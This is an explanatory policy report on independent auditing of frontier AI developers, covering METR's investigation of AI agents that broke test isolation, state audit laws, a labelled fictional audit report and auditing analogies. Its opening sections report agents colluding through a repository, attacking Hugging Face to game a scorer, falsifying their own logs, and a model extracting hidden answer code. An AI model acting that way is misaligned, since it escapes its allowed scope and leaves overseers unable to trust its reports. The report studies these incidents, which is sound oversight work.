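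The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a small team can learn and how narrow its conclusions can be. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository, and more than half of those joined the attack.

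METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports three investigators' answers to seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, one of which OpenAI had requested. Two of the investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board.

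The investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. The ones the investigators spotted were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. An auditor normally treats a log as better evidence than a person's account, but here the agents had altered some of the logs.

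The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

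They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, though, and could only ask for data. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

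The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that these agents had lied. It still thought the work would have been infeasible in the time available without them.

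OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day that METR's team released its 91-page outside analysis, according to Fortune (2026). The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI had used the team's work in its own analysis, so where the two documents agree, they should not count as two fully independent confirmations.

This was an investigation rather than an audit, because the team answered questions instead of checking OpenAI against a standard. The team's account of what the agents did is well supported. But the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators made no finding on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions, which someone suing the company for negligence would need to know.

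### What tests cannot settle

An auditor can prove that a model is able to write working attack code by getting it to do so. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because a better prompt, extra tools or more time might have worked. Auditors therefore tend to report that they found no evidence of an ability within a certain period, which is accurate but easy to misread as proof that the ability is absent.

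Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and every one is safe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If users have a million such conversations a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is doubtful for conversations with a user who has been awake all night.

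Sometimes an auditor can't settle what its own test measured. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon," the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

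The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be correct, but a reader who saw nothing else might assume that it came from METR's own test. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

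A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

The product may change after the audit even if the model doesn't. A developer can rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, connect the model to new tools or loosen a filter. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift." At AAL-2 and above, auditors would check that the system they examined is the one people are using. The paper also proposes certificates that lapse automatically after a material change, but experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

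These problems are getting worse as models improve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### How many auditors are there?

The Frontier Model Forum says few organizations can do this work. Brundage and colleagues want someone to fund regular public estimates of total audit capacity. The available figures mostly describe particular organizations and projects.

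METR, the most prominent auditor, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the minimum price Brundage and colleagues estimate, though METR also has research to fund and doesn't charge developers for its assessments. People seem scarcer than money. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic, and the Hugging Face investigation had a team of three, who used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

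Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Three or six people can't cover every role at a frontier developer.

The number of organizations involved is growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements grant less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

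METR is on both companies' lists, and it also assessed risks at Google and Meta earlier in 2026. If its methods have a blind spot, several developers' reports could share it. Brundage and colleagues want a larger and more varied pool of auditors partly for this reason. They suggest giving extra training to academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

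## What do current laws require of audits and their written reports?

Developers and outside assessors have mostly negotiated the terms of their work between themselves, but legislators are beginning to set some of them. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has passed rules on who may audit AI systems and what auditors must write down, but it does not require developers to hire one. The federal government has obtained voluntary promises from six companies, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers.

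| Regime | Who is covered | Is an audit mandatory? | Start date | Who may audit | What becomes public | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | January 1, 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | Illinois Attorney General |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | No | January 1, 2029 | Auditors registered with the state | Details about the auditor, but not its reports | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General |
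| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state to designate them as IVOs | No | Criteria due May 1, 2027 | IVOs | The criteria for becoming an IVO | Government Operations Agency |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | No, but the signers promised one | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Nothing announced | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, if they sign | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions | August 2025 | Qualified independent evaluators | Summaries, where necessary | European Commission, under the AI Act |

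### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act requires audits only of "large frontier developers," which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a dangerous model but less revenue would not have to be audited. Large frontier developers must retain an auditor each year from 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

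The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Section 10 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check this properly, an auditor will have to compare the developer's public statements with its internal records. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so a developer could fail to report one and still pass its audit.

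In Illinois, as under California's SB 53, the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, so an auditor may find more failures at a company that sets more ambitious commitments. The Illinois law improves on SB 53 because an independent auditor will check whether the company kept those commitments.

For people now suing over chatbots, the larger problem is that the Act covers only catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or expert help with a biological weapon. The Raine family's suit concerns one death, so an Illinois audit of OpenAI might not mention self-harm safeguards. Its findings about how the company approves releases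 could still help the family's lawyers.

Illinois will not license or choose the auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the audited company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but Brundage and colleagues found no sufficiently detailed standards for frontier AI. Until such standards exist, two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work and both plausibly claim to have complied.

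The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't expressly mention staff interviews or direct tests of the model. A developer might argue that neither counts as "materials," so a careful auditor would write both into the contract.

To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These precautions are sensible, but they could leave the auditor with almost no record of the evidence behind her conclusions, and Illinois doesn't require her to keep working papers. Years later, her report may be the only detailed account of what she saw.

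The written report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the rationale for it, and any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their safety duties
- the names of the people who took part in the audit
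- their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts
- the method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviation." If employees reviewed 97% of safety alerts on time, auditors might disagree about whether to report a material deviation. A report can also find substantial compliance over the year and still list serious deviations, and each side's lawyers will quote whichever phrase helps them. The explanations in the report are likely to be more useful to a jury than these labels because they can describe what happened, such as a manager skipping a test to meet a launch date.

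Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. It can redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where those concerns permit, it must also describe what kind of information it removed and why. Because the developer writes the summary, it will probably be more favorable than the report. A summary that is materially misleading about the developer's compliance with the framework would violate the Act, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

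Illinois's audit provisions do not give state officials the power to demand the unredacted report, though commentators have disagreed about whether officials can do so. The developer sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and if either asks for access, it receives the report "with redactions."

The confusion probably comes from a later section, which exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to acquire some of these documents. A developer might hand over a full report voluntarily, or the Attorney General might get one through discovery after suing. But the exemption doesn't give the state a right to demand them. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel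 to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), would have created that right. LegiPlex summarizes the bill as requiring developers to let the state's attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

Despite some doubt about whether the Act bars private suits, it expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law. An injured person can therefore still sue for negligence or a defective product, and can try to use the audit report as evidence. That person cannot sue for a violation of the Act itself, because the Act creates no private right of action and only the Attorney General can seek its penalties.

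The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for most developers the share will be much smaller. Developers may worry more about reporting than about the fine, because a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation and must then send the Attorney General a signed report describing the breach, subject to redactions.

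### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026, making California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026).

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency from January 1, 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition isn't limited to frontier models. An outside check of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research probably falls outside the definition, because it didn't test compliance with any California law.

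Registration shows relatively little about an auditor's quality. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, its qualifications, a description of its services, and a written procedure that refers to the standards it uses. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, which should discourage lawyers from telling a jury that California approved the auditor.

In California, a registered auditor's written report must cover the audit's scope, its results and the evidence behind them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must also suggest fixes for deficiencies where appropriate and disclose the audit's limits, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Illinois requires a description of the method but no separate statement of limits. It also requires the names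 and conflicts of interest of the people who did the work, which California's list omits. A good auditor would include all of this in either state.

The signatures also mean different things. In Illinois the lead auditor certifies the results, while in California the auditor signs a statement that the audit was conducted in accordance with the registration law. A reader who knows only that an auditor "signed the report" can't tell whether she vouched for the results or the procedure.

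California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. This is the most valuable part of the law for future lawsuits, because the defendant will no longer be the only one who has the evidence. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or file it with the state. The auditor gives it to the company, and an injured person would normally have to find out that it exists and request it in discovery.

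AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work or seeking a job with the company during the audit. The final law dropped a provision that would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterward. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards. If auditors break the rules, the agency can remove them from the registry after giving them a chance to respond, and can refer them to the state's attorney general.

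SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will set the criteria and designate auditors that meet them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, and these must consider conflicts of interest, poor documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Each IVO will send the state an annual report on its own methods, governance and funding, so a plaintiff would not find the IVO's conclusions about a particular developer there.

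The law expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO. It gives companies an incentive to do so by making an audit relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI if the audit was performed to a standard identified under the law.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI auditors to apply, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not create that commission. The agency will identify existing standards and draw up criteria for IVOs, but it does not have to write a detailed safety standard for frontier models.

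Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The order moves the agency's deadline for setting the IVO criteria under SB 813 from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027. It also requires the agency to complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The summary on Mondaq gives May 1 for the registry in one place and December 1 in another, so December is the better-supported date. The order does not change the January 1, 2029, date on which AB 1405 makes unregistered audits illegal.

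The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by November 16, 2026, including whether to place auditors permanently inside frontier laboratories. Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

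Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes two further proposals about auditors. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licenses of those that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, instead of letting developers choose them. Together, the recommendations would make California's voluntary arrangement stricter than Illinois's. None of them is law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

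### Washington

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require frontier developers to be audited by federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) and would override state law. MLex (2026) reported that federal AI legislation was still stalled on September 10. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it did pass, the final wording of the override would determine how much of the Illinois and California audit rules survived.

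The Illinois Act provides for federal rules that do not preempt state law. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the Act. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, along with comparable incident reporting. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act. This would spare companies from undergoing two similar audits a year while still requiring one.

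The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

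The companies set dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired before there are minimum standards for them to check. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the end of January.

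Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Their job is also unclear. The September accord has the auditor assess whether the controls are working, while the December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety." An auditor could examine a company's controls every January without monitoring any model during the rest of the year.

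These commitments might still produce useful reports sooner than Illinois law does. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review whose results go only to its board. If someone later sued, the contract would be worth requesting in discovery because it would show what the company asked the auditor to examine.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they meet the extra duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined.

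Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, and to give those evaluators enough access, information and time. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. It also exempts a developer that searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. That developer must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few auditors are available, the second exemption could matter a lot.

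This is mainly an evaluation of the model, whereas Illinois requires an audit of the company. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the company followed every step in its framework without running any new tests on the model. Ideally, a court would have both the evaluation and the audit report.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the developer includes any available reports from external evaluators in a larger report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer publishes a summary of that larger report only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The duties in the AI Act itself are mandatory, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine developers of these models from August 2026.

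### An invented audit report

No one has yet written a report under the Illinois Act. A short one might look like this.

> **The company, models, auditors and events in this sample report are fictional.** We audited Northmoor AI's compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and version 3 of Northmoor's safety framework (attached) from January 1 to December 31, 2028. The audit covers Tern 4.1 (through September 11) and Tern 4.2 (from September 12). At Northmoor's office, we read the unredacted framework, test logs, release records and records of all 2,140 network-intrusion alerts. We also interviewed 14 employees and ran our own tests on Tern 4.2. Northmoor did not let us copy records or take notes away. We found two material deviations. First, the framework requires new cyberattack tests before any release that gives the model new tools. Tern 4.2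 could run commands on outside servers, which Tern 4.1 could not, but Northmoor released it on September 12 and did not run the tests until October 30. The results moved the model from low to medium risk, and Northmoor restricted the tool on November 2. Managers told us they had considered the tool a minor change, but the framework has no exception for minor changes. We recommend that the release system block untested versions. Second, the framework requires an employee to open every intrusion alert within 24 hours. In a random sample of 60 alerts, employees opened four late, one of them after nine days. Northmoor blamed staff absences, and we recommend a backup reviewer. We also reviewed internal controls and found that the head of safety can stop a release but did not receive the checklist for Tern 4.2. We did not determine whether any late alert involved a real intrusion, and we did not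 examine risks outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, such as self-harm by users. In our opinion, Northmoor substantially complied with the Act and its framework during the period, except for the two deviations. We relied partly on samples and might not have detected deliberate concealment. We express no opinion on whether either model is safe. The appendix names our three auditors and their past employers, and explains how we manage conflicts. None of the auditors has worked for Northmoor, which paid us a fixed fee. Lead auditor Miriam Castell signed this report and certified its results on March 9, 2029.

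Suppose a hospital sues Northmoor in 2030, alleging that an AI agent running on Tern broke into its patient records on October 10, 2028. The case reaches trial in 2033. By then, Northmoor has retired the model and several of the employees have left.

The hospital's lawyer first needs the version numbers and the period the report covers. The name "Tern" alone would not be enough, because only Tern 4.2 could run commands on outside servers. October 10 falls within the 48 days when Northmoor was selling that version without the required tests. If the report gave only its signing date in March 2029, a reader might assume it described the product after the repair. A better report would also identify the exact model file and list the tools and hidden instructions in use, since a company can change those without changing the version number.

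Northmoor may have rewritten its framework several times by 2033. The lawyer needs the version that applied in 2028, because a release that broke the old rule might be acceptable under the new one. Illinois requires companies to publish material changes within 30 days but doesn't expressly require them to keep old versions online, so the auditor was wise to attach a copy of the 2028 version.

The lawyer can use the access field to see where to look for evidence. The auditor has no copies of the alert records, so the hospital must get them from Northmoor. The field also helps the lawyer interpret gaps in the report. The auditor saw the records of all 2,140 alerts but examined only 60 in detail, so the hospital's absence from the report means very little.

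The first deviation is useful mainly because its dates let the hospital argue that a test before release would have led Northmoor to restrict the tool before October 10. Northmoor can answer that the restriction would not have stopped this particular agent, and the report doesn't show whether it would have. If the auditor had written only that "Northmoor did not complete certain tests on schedule," the hospital could not have made its argument.

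For the second deviation, a reader needs the sample size as well as the number of late alerts. Four late alerts out of 60 is about 7%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%, or roughly 40 to 350 late alerts over the year. The hospital still has to find out whether any of them concerned its own network.

The hospital can use the internal-controls field to find someone to question. The head of safety could have stopped the release, so the lawyer will want to know who failed to send her the checklist.

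Northmoor's lawyer will probably quote the words "substantially complied." The limits and the rest of the opinion help a jury see how little that phrase proves about October 10. They also protect Northmoor from unfair inferences. For example, the family of a user who harmed himself could not fairly argue that the auditor had examined the self-harm safeguards and found them inadequate.

The signature identifies someone who can explain the report, and its date shows the latest point at which the auditor's knowledge was current. Castell may have died or forgotten the details by 2033, so the names of the other two auditors could be more useful than hers.

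The hospital may also need the unredacted report, because Northmoor could have blacked out the description of the tool on cybersecurity grounds. Illinois requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years." If "a frontier model" means the audited model, and Northmoor retired Tern in June 2029, the company could destroy its copy in June 2034. Another rule, such as the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, could require it to keep the report longer. An auditor subject to California's rule would have to keep the report and its supporting documents until March 2039.

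## Can auditors paid by the companies they audit be trusted?

Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire another the next year. This arrangement rewards leniency, though an auditor may well be honest anyway. Researchers who studied a similar arrangement in India found that auditors routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. The same auditing firms were more truthful at factories that could not choose or pay them.

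### How payment biases an audit

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years. In the first year she finds that the company skipped a test, and she has to decide whether this is a material deviation. She keeps this year's fee either way, but if she reports the deviation and the developer replaces her, she loses $4 million of future work. If she lets it go, probably nobody will find out. This can affect even an honest auditor, because "material" is vague and she can sincerely persuade herself that the skipped test was minor.

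A developer can get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer skipped a test, and three of the five available auditors would consider the omission material and report it. If a regulator picked an auditor at random, the report would have a 60% chance of mentioning the skipped test. If the developer can talk to all five before hiring one, it can choose one of the other two, and the chance falls to zero.

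Auditing for free removes only part of the conflict of interest. METR does not charge developers but still needs their cooperation, and a developer that dislikes one report can give it less access for the next.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

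Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

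- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use her.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
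- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, which might explain part of the gap. That is a weaker explanation for so many readings just below the limit, especially since some auditors charged too little to cover the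 work of taking any measurements.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, across all the air and water pollutants studied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new rules merely attracted better auditors.

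Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% above the limit. Truthful audits apparently changed what a plant did only if the owner expected somebody to act on them.

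The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels once their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change helped, but that comparison was not randomized.

### What a pass was worth

The particulate figures show how little a reader could learn from a clean report. Of 100 plants under the old rules, 59 would break the limit and 41 would comply, but auditors would fail only 7 and pass 93. If every compliant plant passed, 52 of those passes would be false. A plant that passed would therefore have a 41/93, or 44%, chance of complying, compared with 41% before the audit.

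If false passes fell by 80%, from 52 to about 10, there would be about 51 passes, 41 of them deserved. A plant that passed would then have about an 80% chance of complying.

The assumption favors the auditors, because if they had picked the seven failures at random, the chance after a pass would have stayed at 41%. The calculation also applies the 80% reduction to particulates alone, although the experiment measured it across all pollutants. Under the old rules, about 56% of all the engineers' readings were legal. With that figure, the same method gives a chance of 66% after a pass under the old rules and about 91% after a pass under the new ones.

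If every compliant plant passed, then the seven that failed were all noncompliant. An auditor has little reason to invent a violation by her own client, so she is more believable when she reports a violation than when she reports compliance.

These percentages can't be applied to AI. The calculation starts from the share of plants that break the limit, and nobody knows what share of developers break their own safety frameworks. A second engineer can re-measure a chimney's emissions the following week, whereas deciding whether a developer "substantially complied" with a framework takes judgment. AI auditors are also few and well known. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives in such concentrated markets because their reputations matter more, but add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

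For AI, the comparison of rules is more useful than the percentages. Gujarat had certified auditors, a limit on repeat work and a serious penalty for false reports, but its audits were still nearly worthless for some pollutants.

### Jensen Farms

An auditor can also write down the truth and then give the client an excellent grade anyway.

In the late summer of 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado infected 146 people in 28 states with the bacterium listeria. Thirty of them had died by the following January, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

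Most of the large retailers that buy produce required growers to get third-party audits. One retailer supplied a list of about ten acceptable firms, and the farm chose Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. In August 2010, Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the farm's packing plant a score of 95% and a "superior" rating. He had worked for the farm as a consultant. The owners said that after the audit he advised them to consider replacing the machine that cooled the melons in recirculating water, because it was a possible source of contamination. They bought a machine that had been used for potatoes and stopped putting chlorine in the water. Walzel told the committee's staff he didn't remember whether he had given any advice.

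Another Bio Food Safety auditor, James Dilorio, inspected the plant on July 25, 2011. In about four hours he found three "major" deficiencies, including a lack of hot water for washing hands, and gave the plant a score of 96%, again rated "superior." He noted on the front page that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution, but took off no points for it. Using untreated water went against Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance but broke no regulation, and Primus's policy was to deduct points only for breaking regulations. About seven weeks later, FDA inspectors found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the plant. The agency named the untreated water and the potato machine as probable causes.

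The committee's staff did not find that the farm had bought its score, and a randomly assigned auditor using the same checklist would probably have given a similar score. But payment may have influenced the checklist. Primus passed about 98% of the facilities it audited between 2008 and 2010. Its president said it would "be a rogue element" if it held growers to more than the industry's baseline, and a firm that marked growers down for ignoring guidance might well have lost them to a firm that didn't. Buyers didn't push for stricter audits either. Executives at the farm's distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing audit to fix something.

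CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* reports that, as with Jensen Farms, private auditors had given high ratings to a peanut processor and an egg producer shortly before outbreaks in 2009 and 2010.

An AI audit could fail in the same way. If the developer's framework leaves out an important precaution, an honest auditor can mention the gap on page one and still conclude that the developer complied with the framework. Anyone relying on an audit should therefore read its findings before its conclusion about compliance.

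### Freedman, Scholl and the rating agencies

In 2026 two policy specialists disagreed about whether a market of private verifiers could avoid these problems. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman argues that it could. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs) and takes no corporate donations.

Freedman notes that a Supreme Court ruling lets the president remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will, so an agency that judged AI models could come under pressure to reach convenient conclusions. Freedman would leave political choices, such as how much risk is acceptable and how to punish violators, to elected officials and agencies that answer to them. Competing private verifiers would measure the risks and report to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they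 would lose their accreditation if they lost their independence.

The best reason to want such a market is that it would build expertise outside the developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that most people who understand frontier AI safety work for the developers. Steady demand for verification would give them somewhere else to work, and would give insurers the outside information they need to cover the largest risks. Verifiers could also improve their methods without waiting for legislators to rewrite a statute. Relying on companies to disclose their own incidents is a poor alternative. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the public knows about the 2026 break-ins by AI agents only because the companies decided to disclose them.

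Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that verifiers would compete to please developers, who would want quick, cheap and undemanding audits. He compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to grade each bundle. If the agency hesitated to award AAA, the safest grade, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, but a strict agency would have lost customers immediately.

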